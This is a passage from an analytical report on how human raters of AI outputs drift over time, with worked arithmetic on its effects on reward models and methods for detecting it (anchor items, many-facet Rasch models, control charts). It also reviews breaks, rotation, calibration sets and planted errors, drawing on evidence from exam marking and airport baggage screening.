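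The paper's arithmetic applies to any shift that raters share, whether or not stress causes it. If raters make a fraction f of the labels in a changed state, and that state changes their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the pooled rate changes by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels are affected and the chance shifts by 15 percentage points, the pooled rate shifts by three points, however many labels the developer collects.

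Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. The three-point shift stays the same size, but the uncertainty around it grows. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

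It is hard to test any of this with public datasets, because they don't always identify raters and seldom record what each rater has already seen. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets also lack the repeated items or timing information that their checks needed.

If preference data doesn't identify raters, an analyst who sees labels become more lenient can't rule out that lenient new raters replaced strict experienced ones. If no items are repeated, the analyst also can't rule out that the later answers were better. And without a record of what each rater has seen, the analyst can't tell whether a rater changed because she had read 200 invented citations or because she had been in the job for a year.

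### What a falling penalty does to a reward model

Even without good evidence of how far raters drift, one can work out what a given amount of drift would do. Take pairs of answers that are alike except that one contains an invented citation. In the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, the difference between their scores is then the penalty that raters place on the flaw. If the penalty is β:

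P(clean answer preferred) = σ(β)

To learn the penalty, the developer chooses the value that makes the recorded choices most likely. Suppose the clean answer wins k of n comparisons. The logarithm of the likelihood is k ln σ(β) + (n − k) ln(1 − σ(β)), and its slope is k − nσ(β). The slope is zero when σ(β) equals k/n, so the best estimate of the penalty is:

β = ln[k / (n − k)]

The reward model therefore reproduces the raters' pooled win rate, regardless of when they made each choice. Suppose β is 2.0 for the first half of the collection, so raters choose the clean answer 88% of the time. Halfway through, β falls to 0.5 and the rate drops to 62%. The pooled rate is 75%, and the fitted penalty is about 1.11, a little below the average of the two penalties, 1.25, because σ flattens out as it approaches 100%.

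The weaker penalty matters most when the flawed answer has other merits. Suppose the answer with the invented citation is clearer, and raters value the extra clarity at 1.5 points. At first they penalize the citation by 2.0 points and prefer the clean answer 62% of the time. After the penalty falls to 0.5, they prefer the clean answer only 27% of the time. The pooled rate is 45%, so the reward model learns to rank the flawed answer higher.

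Random mistakes would not have produced this result. If raters kept their original penalty but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, they would still choose the clean answer about 60% of the time. Random flips move every preference towards 50%, but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels.

Training on the scores can magnify the difference. Developers usually reward a language model for high scores and penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the ideal outcome, in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give the clean and the flawed answer, and λ is 0.5. It would end up giving the flawed answer 1.8% of the time with the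 original penalty of 2.0 for the flaw, and 9.8% of the time, more than five times as often, with the fitted penalty of 1.11. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, so these numbers only illustrate how training can magnify a modest change in the penalty for the flaw.

Rater drift may also be confounded with anything else that changed during data collection. If a developer gathers medical questions in the spring and legal ones in the autumn, the reward model could learn a penalty of 2.0 for invented citations in medicine and 0.5 in law. Raters would then appear to care less about invented citations in legal answers, even though the difference came from drift between spring and autumn.

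### Damage that accuracy figures miss

Wu measured what bad labels do to real reward models by reversing a random share of the preferences in a public dataset before training. With 10% of labels reversed, the models' accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved in a small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were.

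Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When half of the training labels were reversed, which leaves nothing to learn from, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Drift would tend to affect the close pairs. In the example above, the fall in the penalty changes the result by 35 percentage points when the flawed answer is clearer, but by only about two when the clean answer is already three points better for other reasons. However, Wu reversed every label in the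 chosen group, and drift would reverse only some.

Drift would be even harder for a developer to spot than random errors. Developers usually test a reward model on preferences held out from the same data collection. If the raters' standard slipped, the test labels reflect the lower standard too, and a model that has learned to penalize the error less will match them well.

The tweet experiment is a small example of a difference in labels that doesn't show up in accuracy. Kern and colleagues trained classifiers on the labels from each version of the task and tested them on labels from all the versions combined. In the two-pass versions, the share of tweets people called offensive differed by almost five percentage points depending on which question came first, but the classifiers trained on those labels were 79.4% and 79.7% accurate.

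### Why more raters don't help

A majority vote works as long as each rater is more likely than not to choose the clean answer. The table shows how often the clean answer wins for three penalties, assuming raters judge independently.

| Penalty (β) | One rater | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 72% | 90% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 41% | 31% |

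A negative penalty means that raters slightly prefer the flawed answer, perhaps because they have come to see a citation as a sign of care and no longer check whether it is real. Each rater then chooses the clean answer 45% of the time, but a majority of five chooses it only 41% of the time. Adding raters makes the label worse because majority voting amplifies the tendency they share.

Voting can also hide drift before it reaches that point. In the table, when the penalty falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the rate for 25 raters drops only from almost 100% to 90%. Because only the winner of each vote is recorded, the developer can't see that the votes have become much closer.

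Agreement between raters is no better a warning, because it measures whether they share a standard, not whether that standard has changed. Suppose half of the pairs differ only in the invented citation, and in the other half the flawed answer is also clearer by 2.0 points. At the start, two raters agree on 79% of the first kind of pair and on 50% of the second, where the greater clarity offsets the flaw. After the penalty for the invented citation falls to 0.5, they agree on 53% and 70%. Overall agreement drops only from about 65% to 62%, while the share of choices that favour the clean answer falls from 69% to 40%.

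Agreement falls on the plain pairs because raters who care less about the flaw have little else to go on, and it rises on the others because raters now choose by clarity. Overall agreement could therefore rise or fall depending on the mix of pairs, so a developer can't use it to tell the direction of drift. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority could even do harm, since a rater who disagrees may be the last one who still looks references up.

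### Scores from different months

Drift also distorts comparisons between models rated at different times. Suppose raters deduct two points from an answer with an invented citation in March, but only half a point in September. The March model invents citations in 20% of its answers, which lowers its average score by 0.4 points. The September model does so in 40% of its answers, but its average drops by only 0.2 points. If the two are otherwise equally good, the September model scores higher even though it invents citations twice as often.

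The Bradley-Terry formula for reward models uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. A score of 3 from a model trained in March therefore cannot be compared directly with a score of 3 from one trained in September, even if the raters have not changed. If the raters have drifted, the gaps between scores are not comparable either, since an invented citation lowers the score by 2.0 points on one scale and 0.5 on the other.

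If the September raters compare both models side by side, they apply one standard to both, which removes part of the problem. They would correctly prefer the March model, but by a smaller margin than the March raters would have. To measure how far the standard has moved, a developer needs to have raters score some of the same answers in both months. Statistical tools such as many-facet Rasch models and control charts can then use those answers as a fixed reference.

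## How to measure rater drift

A developer can measure drift by hiding answers with known flaws among raters' normal work and comparing how the raters handle them at different times. Researchers call these answers anchor items. The method comes mostly from educational testing, where an essay should get the same mark on the last day of marking as on the first.

### Setting up an audit

The developer first decides which flaws to track, since a rater can become lenient about flattery while staying strict about invented citations. Each flaw needs its own anchors, and each flawed anchor needs a sound counterpart, such as the same answer with a real reference. Without sound anchors, the developer can't count false alarms, and so can't tell whether raters have lost sensitivity to a flaw or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting it. The anchors should also vary in difficulty, because raters may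 still catch every obvious flaw long after they have started to miss subtler ones.

Experts then agree on the right label for each anchor and write down their reasons. The developer should choose anchors by these labels, not by how raters scored the items before. Suppose a rater catches 80% of invented citations, all equally hard to spot, and the developer tests her again on 100 that she caught. She will catch about 80 of them, so her hit rate will seem to have dropped from 100% to about 80% even though she hasn't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato found in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that ignoring how the rescored sample was chosen seriously biases estimates of drift.

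The simplest design is to divide the anchors at random into matched sets and use a new set in each period, so no rater sees an item twice. The alternative is to show raters the same items again months later. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this with 80 uses of "rather than", though over a shorter time. Reusing items requires fewer of them, but raters may remember them.

Anchors should look like the surrounding work and appear at random points in it, because neighbouring items affect judgements. Meadows and Billington's review of research on exam marking describes an experiment in which student teachers gave average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. The number of anchors should stay constant. If 2% of 1,000 ordinary outputs are flawed and the developer adds 50 flawed and 50 sound anchors, the flawed share rises to more than 6%. Raters may then flag more readily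 than they would without the audit, so changing the number of anchors partway through could look like drift.

Raters get no feedback on anchors, because feedback would teach them the answers and could shift their criterion. For each anchor, the developer records who judged it and when, how long the rater had been working that day, and how many examples of the flaw they had already seen. The developer calculates d′ and c from the hit and false-alarm rates for each period. Preference annotators instead judge pairs of answers that differ only in the flaw, and the developer tracks how often they choose the one without the flaw.

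### What happens to exam markers

Meadows and Billington describe a study in which readers at California State University scored two essays on a six-point scale, then scored them again a year later among a huge number of others. Only 20% of the second scores matched the first, and 17% differed by more than two points. These figures don't show whether the readers had become stricter or more lenient.

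Congdon and McQueen (2000) looked for changes in severity, or how harshly a marker scores work of a given quality. Sixteen examiners marked pieces of writing over seven days, with two examiners for each piece, and the first day's pieces were marked again at the end. Ten of the 16 examiners were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. Exam boards often measure a marker's severity once and adjust all her marks by the same amount, which would not have worked for these examiners on every day.

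The average changes were smaller in England's 2008 writing test for 14-year-olds. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number* (2009) compares markers' scores with those of an expert panel over a series of checks. Most changes were not statistically significant. On the shorter writing task, however, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. They had started about 0.4 and 0.9 marks too strict, respectively, so the drift brought them closer to the panel's scores. The markers knew that they were being monitored and could lose their jobs, which may have kept them more consistent than usual. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found no significant overall drift in monitoring data from the same test, although individual markers' severity was unstable.

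Markers can also drift in opposite directions. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay markers through five periods and found that harsh and lenient markers both moved towards the average severity. Team leaders passed on feedback about drift during the marking, so the markers might have behaved differently without it.

Findings over longer periods conflict. Meadows and Billington cite a study in which most judges kept much the same level of severity for ten years, but *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable between 2002 and 2014. Even when markers change, the effect on results can be tiny. In Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, some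 essay scoring became stricter over time and some more lenient, but the total effect was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

Exam markers therefore show no general tendency to become lenient, but individuals change often enough to need checking. People who rate AI output may be less stable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that testing companies use large pools of highly trained markers, many of them career raters, while AI developers often hire people through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. Training may also affect drift. In a study of people judging school drama performances over a month, novices' severity changed nearly four times as much as experts'.

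### Changes that comparisons between raters miss

Agreement between raters can't reveal a shift they all share. If every rater starts adding one point to every score, and no score reaches the top of the scale, their agreement and the correlation between their scores will stay the same.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings made between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout. Another joined in May and scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. As a result, the average raw score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After correcting for the stricter reviewer, the researchers found that the agent was improving by about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

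They could make this correction because the two reviewers had shared nine batches. But if both had become more lenient at the same rate, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it hadn't. The researchers had to assume this did not happen.

A changing mix of cases causes the same problem. Between March and May, the share of the agent's interviews that were for software jobs rose from 17% to 27%, and later in the year fewer applicants came through referrals. Zhang and Esposito can't rule out that such changes affected the scores.

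Suppose raters catch 90% of crude invented citations and 50% of plausible ones. If three-quarters of a model's invented citations are crude, raters catch 80% overall. If three-quarters of the next model's are plausible, raters catch only 60%, even though their judgement hasn't changed. Anchors avoid this problem because the developer controls the mix. If three-quarters of the anchors are always crude, raters whose judgement hasn't changed will still catch 80% of them.

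### Separating raters from outputs

Exam boards often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, to separate the quality of an essay from the severity of its marker. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to AI outputs. In its common form, the model gives the odds that a rater will choose score k over the score just below it:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

- B is the quality of the output.
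- D is the difficulty of the criterion. Outputs may find it harder to score well on factual accuracy than on readability, for example.
- C is the severity of the rater.
- F_k is the difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to score k.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the criterion a difficulty of 0.5, the rater a severity of 0, and the step from 3 to 4 a difficulty of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 1.0 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.3, so among the times the rater gives a 3 or a 4, she gives a 4 about 57% of the time. If her severity drops by 0.5, that share rises to 69%, even though the answer's quality hasn't changed.

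Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model to analyse scores for news summaries that 15 raters had produced for OpenAI. Three raters were consistently lenient and three mostly severe, and adjusting for these differences changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. The method requires overlap in what raters score, because if one group scores outputs that nobody else sees, the model can't reliably separate harsh raters from poor outputs.

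Studying drift means adding terms for time:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − T − R − F_k

Here T is the change in severity shared by all raters in a given period, and R is the additional change in one rater's severity. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) used a Rasch approach to track raters of a 2002 English literature exam. As scoring went on, some raters' accuracy changed, and others began to use the scale points differently.

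A developer can estimate T only by using anchors, because their quality stays the same from one period to the next. Without anchors, the developer can't distinguish more lenient raters from better outputs, however much data they collect.

A single severity figure for each rater may also be too crude. Zhang and Esposito's stricter reviewer scored the agent 1.40 standard deviations lower on response delays, but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. He also flagged fewer critical failures than his colleague (2.0% against 5.0%). A developer studying invented citations should therefore estimate drift for that flaw separately. The sign of the severity figure also needs care. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate-speech labels, a "severe" rater is less inclined to call a comment hateful.

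Gradual drift is hard to detect even with the right model. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford tested their method on simulated raters in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, and it had more than a 50% chance of detecting practice or fatigue only if the effect was very large. Newer models try to use the data better by assuming that a rater's severity changes little from one day to the next. For *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, ten raters scored 134 essays over four days, and the researchers told five others to score with deliberate biases, such as getting stricter each day. A developer could test an audit the same way, by asking a few raters to drift on purpose and checking whether the analysis identifies them.

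### How many anchors an audit needs

Suppose raters catch 80% of invented citations in the spring and the developer wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 70% by the autumn. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average, the number of flawed anchors needed in each period is:

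n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.7 and p̄ = 0.75, the numerator is about 2.93 and the denominator is 0.01, so the developer needs 294 flawed anchors in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% would take 82 per period, and detecting a fall to 75% would take 1,094.

To find out why the hit rate fell, the developer also has to compare false-alarm rates. If the false-alarm rate was 10% in the spring and the only change is that raters have become more reluctant to flag, it should drop to about 5.5%. Detecting that drop requires about 550 sound anchors in each period.

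Showing raters the same items twice can reduce the number of items needed. If 15% of flawed items go from caught to missed and 5% go from missed to caught, about 155 repeated items are enough to detect the resulting ten-point fall in the catch rate.

Even so, few developers could audit each rater separately. A rater who checks 10,000 answers a year would spend more than a third of a month's work on the 294 anchors for one flaw. Pooling a team's results is more practical, but the formula assumes independent judgements. If ten raters each judge the same 30 anchors, the 300 results contain less information than 300 judgements of different items, because a citation that fools one rater will often fool the others. Pooling can also hide drift when two raters change in opposite directions.

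Comparing two periods also means waiting until the second one ends. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, lets the developer check every week. One type, the exponentially weighted chart, combines each new result with the earlier ones:

new average = 0.2 × this week's hit rate + 0.8 × last week's average

Suppose a team judges 50 flawed anchors a week and normally catches 80% of them. By chance alone, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The weighted average varies less because these fluctuations partly cancel, and its standard deviation settles at a third of that, or 1.9 points. The lower limit, three of these standard deviations below 80%, is about 74.3%.

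If the true hit rate suddenly drops to 70% and each week's result matches it exactly, the weighted average falls to 78.0%, 76.4%, 75.1% and then 74.1%, crossing the limit in the fourth week. Real results will vary, so the signal may come earlier or later. On a chart of the unweighted weekly rates, the limit would be 63%, and a team with a true hit rate of 70% would fall below it only about one week in seven.

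Slow drift takes longer to detect. If the hit rate fell by one point a week, average results would cross the limit in the tenth week, when the true rate would be 70%. The starting rate must also come from enough data, because a chart centred on the wrong figure will give false signals or miss real drift. Even with a good starting rate, a developer running 100 charts for different teams and flaws should expect a false signal every couple of months.

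How often a developer should check for rater drift depends on how fast raters drift. For monitoring an AI agent, Zhang and Esposito derive a best interval of roughly √(2c/κq) weeks between evaluations, where c is the cost of one evaluation, κ reflects the loss from acting on an outdated estimate, and q measures how quickly the agent's reliability changes. The same reasoning applies to raters, so if q is four times as large, the developer should check twice as often. But nobody has a good estimate of q for AI raters, so a developer would have to start with frequent checks and space them out if the results stay steady.

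### What can spoil an audit

Raters may recognise the anchors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that professional standards require testing programmes to protect their content, because exposure changes what the scores mean. Raters can share examples, and an anchor written by last year's model may stand out among newer answers. If raters start to judge old anchors much faster or more accurately than new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably learned to spot the old ones.

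Anchors also go out of date. A software update may make a once-safe command dangerous, and newer models may invent citations that are much more convincing than those in the anchor set. Raters could then keep catching 80% of the anchors while missing most of the invented citations in their real work. Replacing part of the set each period helps, but harder replacements will lower the hit rate even if raters haven't changed, so the developer needs to use old and new anchors side by side for a while.

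The experts who write the answer key can drift too. Suppose a rater flags 80 of 100 flattering answers, including 16 of the 20 mildest. A year later she still flags the other 64 but none of the 20 mildest. If the experts have also stopped counting those 20 as flawed, her hit rate is still 80% (64 of 80). Under the original key it would be 64%.

Keeping the original labels and the reasons for them makes a change in raters' standards visible. For invented citations, the developer can check whether the article exists instead of relying on the experts' standards. For flattery or rudeness, a second panel that hasn't spent the year reading AI outputs could relabel the old anchor items. If its labels match the original ones, the first panel has probably drifted. If they match the first panel's newer labels, public standards may have changed, and the developer has to decide which standard raters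 should follow.

Finally, an audit covers only the flaws that someone thought to include. Zhang and Esposito note that their scores can't reveal a kind of failure missing from the reviewers' form, so they compared the scores with users' support tickets. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which fits the improvement in the scores. User complaints could also alert a developer to flaws that raters have stopped noticing, but users seldom complain about an invented citation if they believe it. To find such errors, the developer could have people from outside the rating team read a random sample of approved outputs each month and check every claim, without a list of flaws to look for.

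## Rotation, breaks, calibration sets and planted errors

When an audit finds that raters are missing more invented citations, the developer's choice of remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired rater but will do little for one who has decided that invented citations don't matter. Most of the trials took place in airports and psychology laboratories, so their results apply to AI review only by analogy.

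### Breaks

European rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a time, after which they must rest for ten minutes or switch to another task. An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues that the limit probably came from vigilance experiments, the line of research that Mackworth began. They report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) that it doesn't come from research on baggage.

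The airport field study mentioned in the section on working sessions tested the limit on session length. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Researchers measured detection with the fake threats that the airport's software adds to real X-rays. The two groups found almost the same share of them, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were working through images unusually fast, which was the case for about 15% of the images. Differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time or workload.

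The screeners with longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about a compulsory hour of screening. But an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues describe also found a decline only at a fast pace. Among screeners who examined more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

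Two simulations compared break schedules. In one, novices searched baggage images for an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and the schedule made no difference to their performance. In the other, professional screeners who worked for an hour without a break did as well as those who rested every 20 minutes, but reported more distress.

For people working at an ordinary pace, comfort is a stronger reason for frequent breaks than better detection. Mackworth's volunteers benefited from half-hour turns, but they couldn't set their own pace. Breaks should therefore help an overseer who watches an agent in real time more than a rater who reads at her own speed.

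A fixed ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work takes up a third of the paid time, so a team needs 50% more people to review the same amount. Letting people stop when they are tired may cost much less, since the airport screeners recorded reasons of their own for stopping early in only 129 of 1,170 sessions.

### Comics and games in crowd work

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested much shorter interruptions with online workers in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. They offered at least an hour's work to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some rated Wikipedia articles, some merged database entries and others identified the subjects of pictures. While working, a third of them occasionally saw a comic, a third could bet part of their earnings in a game, and a third had no diversions. Each combination of task and diversion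 had 30 workers, and pay was equal.

A regression implies that workers on the Wikipedia task did about 4.6 times as many ratings with the comic as without a diversion, and about three times as many with the game. On the picture task, which needed only quick judgements, the game led people to stop working. Accuracy did not change significantly.

*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) continued this work, using a dice game and a story told in instalments as diversions. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the paper, the diversions came about every ten minutes and workers could skip them. Retention on the Wikipedia task rose by about 20%, and accuracy again stayed the same.

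Keeping raters for longer has some value, because experienced readers of AI text can be much better at recognising it. But neither study gives a developer reason to expect that a comic will help raters catch more errors. The accuracy results are hard to interpret, because a diversion may keep bored raters at work who would otherwise have quit, and their mistakes could offset an improvement among the others.

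### Rotation

Rotation moves a rater to different work for days or weeks. It should mainly counteract habituation, which fades when the stimulus is absent, as it did for the students in the phone-app experiment. But habituation tends to return faster each time, so a rater who keeps returning to the same flaw on the same screen may benefit less from each rotation.

The developer also loses a practised rater while she is away. Suppose she catches 80% of invented citations when fresh and 70% after several months, and a newcomer catches 60%. Replacing her with the newcomer lowers detection by ten percentage points, at least until the newcomer improves. Swapping her with a practised rater who has been doing another job raises it by ten. Rotation therefore works best among people who already know both jobs, so the developer has to pay to train everyone in both. These percentages are illustrative,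 because nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI raters' detection declines or recovers.

A rater who switches from checking for invented citations to checking for unsafe commands is still reviewing, so if tiredness or boredom is the problem, she will miss unsafe commands too. A break from all reviewing deals with tiredness and boredom as well as habituation, but she catches no errors during it. Switching may not even end the habituation if the new work looks like the old, because habituation can spread between similar things.

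Changing the order of the work takes fewer resources, but in the English mammogram trial, two readers working in opposite orders did not find more cancers than two readers working in the same order.

Letting each rater specialise may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them. A rater who checks only citations would have less to keep in mind but would see the same flaw all day. As a compromise, a team could give each rater one type of flaw and exchange the types every few weeks. This is untested, as are the rotation policies that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee agents.

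### Calibration sets

Calibration is meant to correct a rater's standard. Before she starts work, she might score 50 answers and, after each one, see the score the experts agreed on and their reasons. Once her scores are close enough to theirs, she moves on to real answers. The developer can repeat the exercise with new examples every month or whenever the guidelines change. Fifty examples a month would add 6% to the work of a rater who checks 10,000 answers a year, and experts would have to prepare 600 examples a year.

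Initial practice with feedback is not enough to keep people's judgement steady. Epping's students had it and still missed half of the rare cancerous cells. Feedback during the work may help more. The essay markers in Hoskens and Wilson's study received it and moved towards the average severity, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

The closest evidence from AI outputs is a programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. People fixed more hidden defects after they learned how their first solutions had turned out, but practice may explain the gain.

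Calibration sets usually concentrate on errors, but good examples may be useful too. In the four experiments in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices who practised recognising 14 categories of harmless object instead of weapons could then search simulated baggage effectively. Similarly, a rater who knows what ordinary commands look like might notice a dangerous one of a type missing from her training. This would not help her spot a convincing invented citation, which looks just like a real one.

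Estimates of how long the benefit lasts seem to conflict. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites experiments in which the effect of a short run of frequent targets wore off over a few dozen trials. In Wolfe's study of skin images, the effect of one set carried over to the next, apparently regardless of how long the gap was. Both results make sense if the effect wears off with new cases rather than with time. In that case, raters should calibrate during a long stretch of work as well as before it.

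The share of flawed answers in a calibration set matters because feedback on rare flaws can make raters more reluctant to flag. If only 1% of the answers are flawed, as in the real work, the rater learns almost every time that the answer was fine. Caruso and colleagues put the extra shift in studies with feedback after every trial at nearly one standard deviation. A set in which half the answers are flawed avoids this, but may teach the rater to flag too much. With a neutral criterion, the reviewer from the first section would flag 14% of sound outputs. That rate may be acceptable when checking for commands that could delete a database, but not when checking for awkward phrasing.

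Some researchers have given people false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more willing to report targets after being told they had missed some in images that contained none. In a mammogram task, telling people they had missed more than they had made them flag too readily. An employer who tried this would be deceiving its raters and teaching them that sound answers were flawed.

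### Fake threats in real baggage

Airports have used planted errors on a large scale for years. Their threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was fake. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, says the system has tens of thousands of images and that the agency regularly adds new threats. Supervisors use the results to choose training for each screener.

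In the field study by Buser and colleagues, fake threats appeared in only about 2% of the images. The airport screened every bag with a fake threat a second time. AI reviewers would need a similar precaution, since finding a planted error could distract them from a real one in the same output.

It is harder to establish whether the fake threats help screeners find real ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't readily find out which settings work best. The agency's own records also had gaps, and the US government's audit office (GAO, 2016) recommended that airports submit complete results and that the agency analyse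 them nationally.

Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn that visual artefacts and implausible scenes could make threat image projection less effective. Fake citations that a developer plants by hand would have the same problem if they didn't resemble the ones its model invents.

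### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried to reverse the effect of rarity in simulated baggage screening. According to Chen and Howe, people first trained on 300 images, half of which contained a weapon. They then searched 1,000 images without feedback, and only 2% of those contained one. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images among these. Half the images in each burst contained a weapon, and people learned after each answer whether they were right.

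With the bursts, people missed weapons no more often when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a weapon. Later studies of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples, found the same shift along with some gain in sensitivity. The method adds a lot of work, since it added 400 images to 1,000.

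Becker and colleagues tested whether extra targets work as well scattered through a task as they do grouped together. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in one block halfway through, and half of these contained a T. For other students, the extra displays were spread through the task, and all 50 contained a T. Both methods reduced misses on the ordinary displays, with no clear difference between them.

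The next experiment tested whether the benefit extends to other targets. 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. The more often they planted a letter, the better people got at finding it. When all the planted targets were one letter, people got no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that planted displays helped by changing where people looked. The 32 participants found 68.0% of the targets without planted displays and 75.6% with them. On displays without a target, they looked at about the same number of items either way, but with planting they looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, such as Qs if it was an O.

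In the last experiment, 81 people saw one letter in 80% of the planted displays and another in 20%, and only about half of them received feedback. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently planted letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. The gain from planting did not depend reliably on feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute it mainly to a change in how common people thought the target was. This explanation fits the design, because planting raised the share of displays with the frequently planted letter from 10% to 27.5%, but the share with the other letter only to 12.5%.

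They still recommend feedback, because people missed about 30% of the planted targets when nobody pointed them out, and a missed target can't change a person's expectations. This feedback should also be less likely than feedback on every item to make people stricter. It appears only when there was something to find, so raters never get a long series of messages confirming that nothing was wrong.

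False alarms were too rare in these experiments to calculate d′. Letters are also much simpler than AI answers. If a rater can learn to look for a broad category such as "unsupported claims", planted errors might help them catch more than exact copies of those errors, but Becker and colleagues say this needs further research.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose 1,000 outputs contain ten real flaws. If the developer adds 50 outputs with planted errors, the rater sees 60 errors in 1,050 outputs, and prevalence rises from 1% to 5.7%. The formula from the section on rarity gives a rough estimate of how much this could help, assuming the rater has a d′ of 2.12, tries to make as few mistakes as possible and can't tell planted errors from real ones.

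| Planted errors | Prevalence the rater sees | Real flaws caught, out of 10 | Sound outputs flagged, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | about 1 | about 1 |
| 50 | 5.7% | about 4 | about 9 |
| 100 | 10% | about 5 | about 18 |

The first 50 planted errors give her 5% more to read, and she catches about three more flaws and raises about eight more false alarms. The next 50 help her catch only about one more flaw. To reach a prevalence of 50%, the developer would have to plant 980 errors, which would nearly double her work. Real people will not follow the formula exactly, but planting errors probably has diminishing returns.

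The type of planted error matters at least as much as the number. Suppose five of the ten real flaws are invented citations and five are wrong doses. If all 50 planted errors are invented citations, the prevalence of invented citations rises from 0.5% to 5.2%, and wrong doses become slightly rarer. The rater may then search the references and pay less attention to the doses. A developer therefore has to plant every type of flaw it cares about, but it can't plant a type it doesn't know about.

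Chen and Howe tested whether planting targets is a better use of people's time than adding a second reader. In one condition, two people searched every image for a faint T, which 4% of the images contained. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a T, which raised prevalence to 44%. In both conditions, further reviewers checked the reports. Planting made people readier to report a T, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity was about the same. Each experiment had only 14 initial searchers, but Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a clinical trial.

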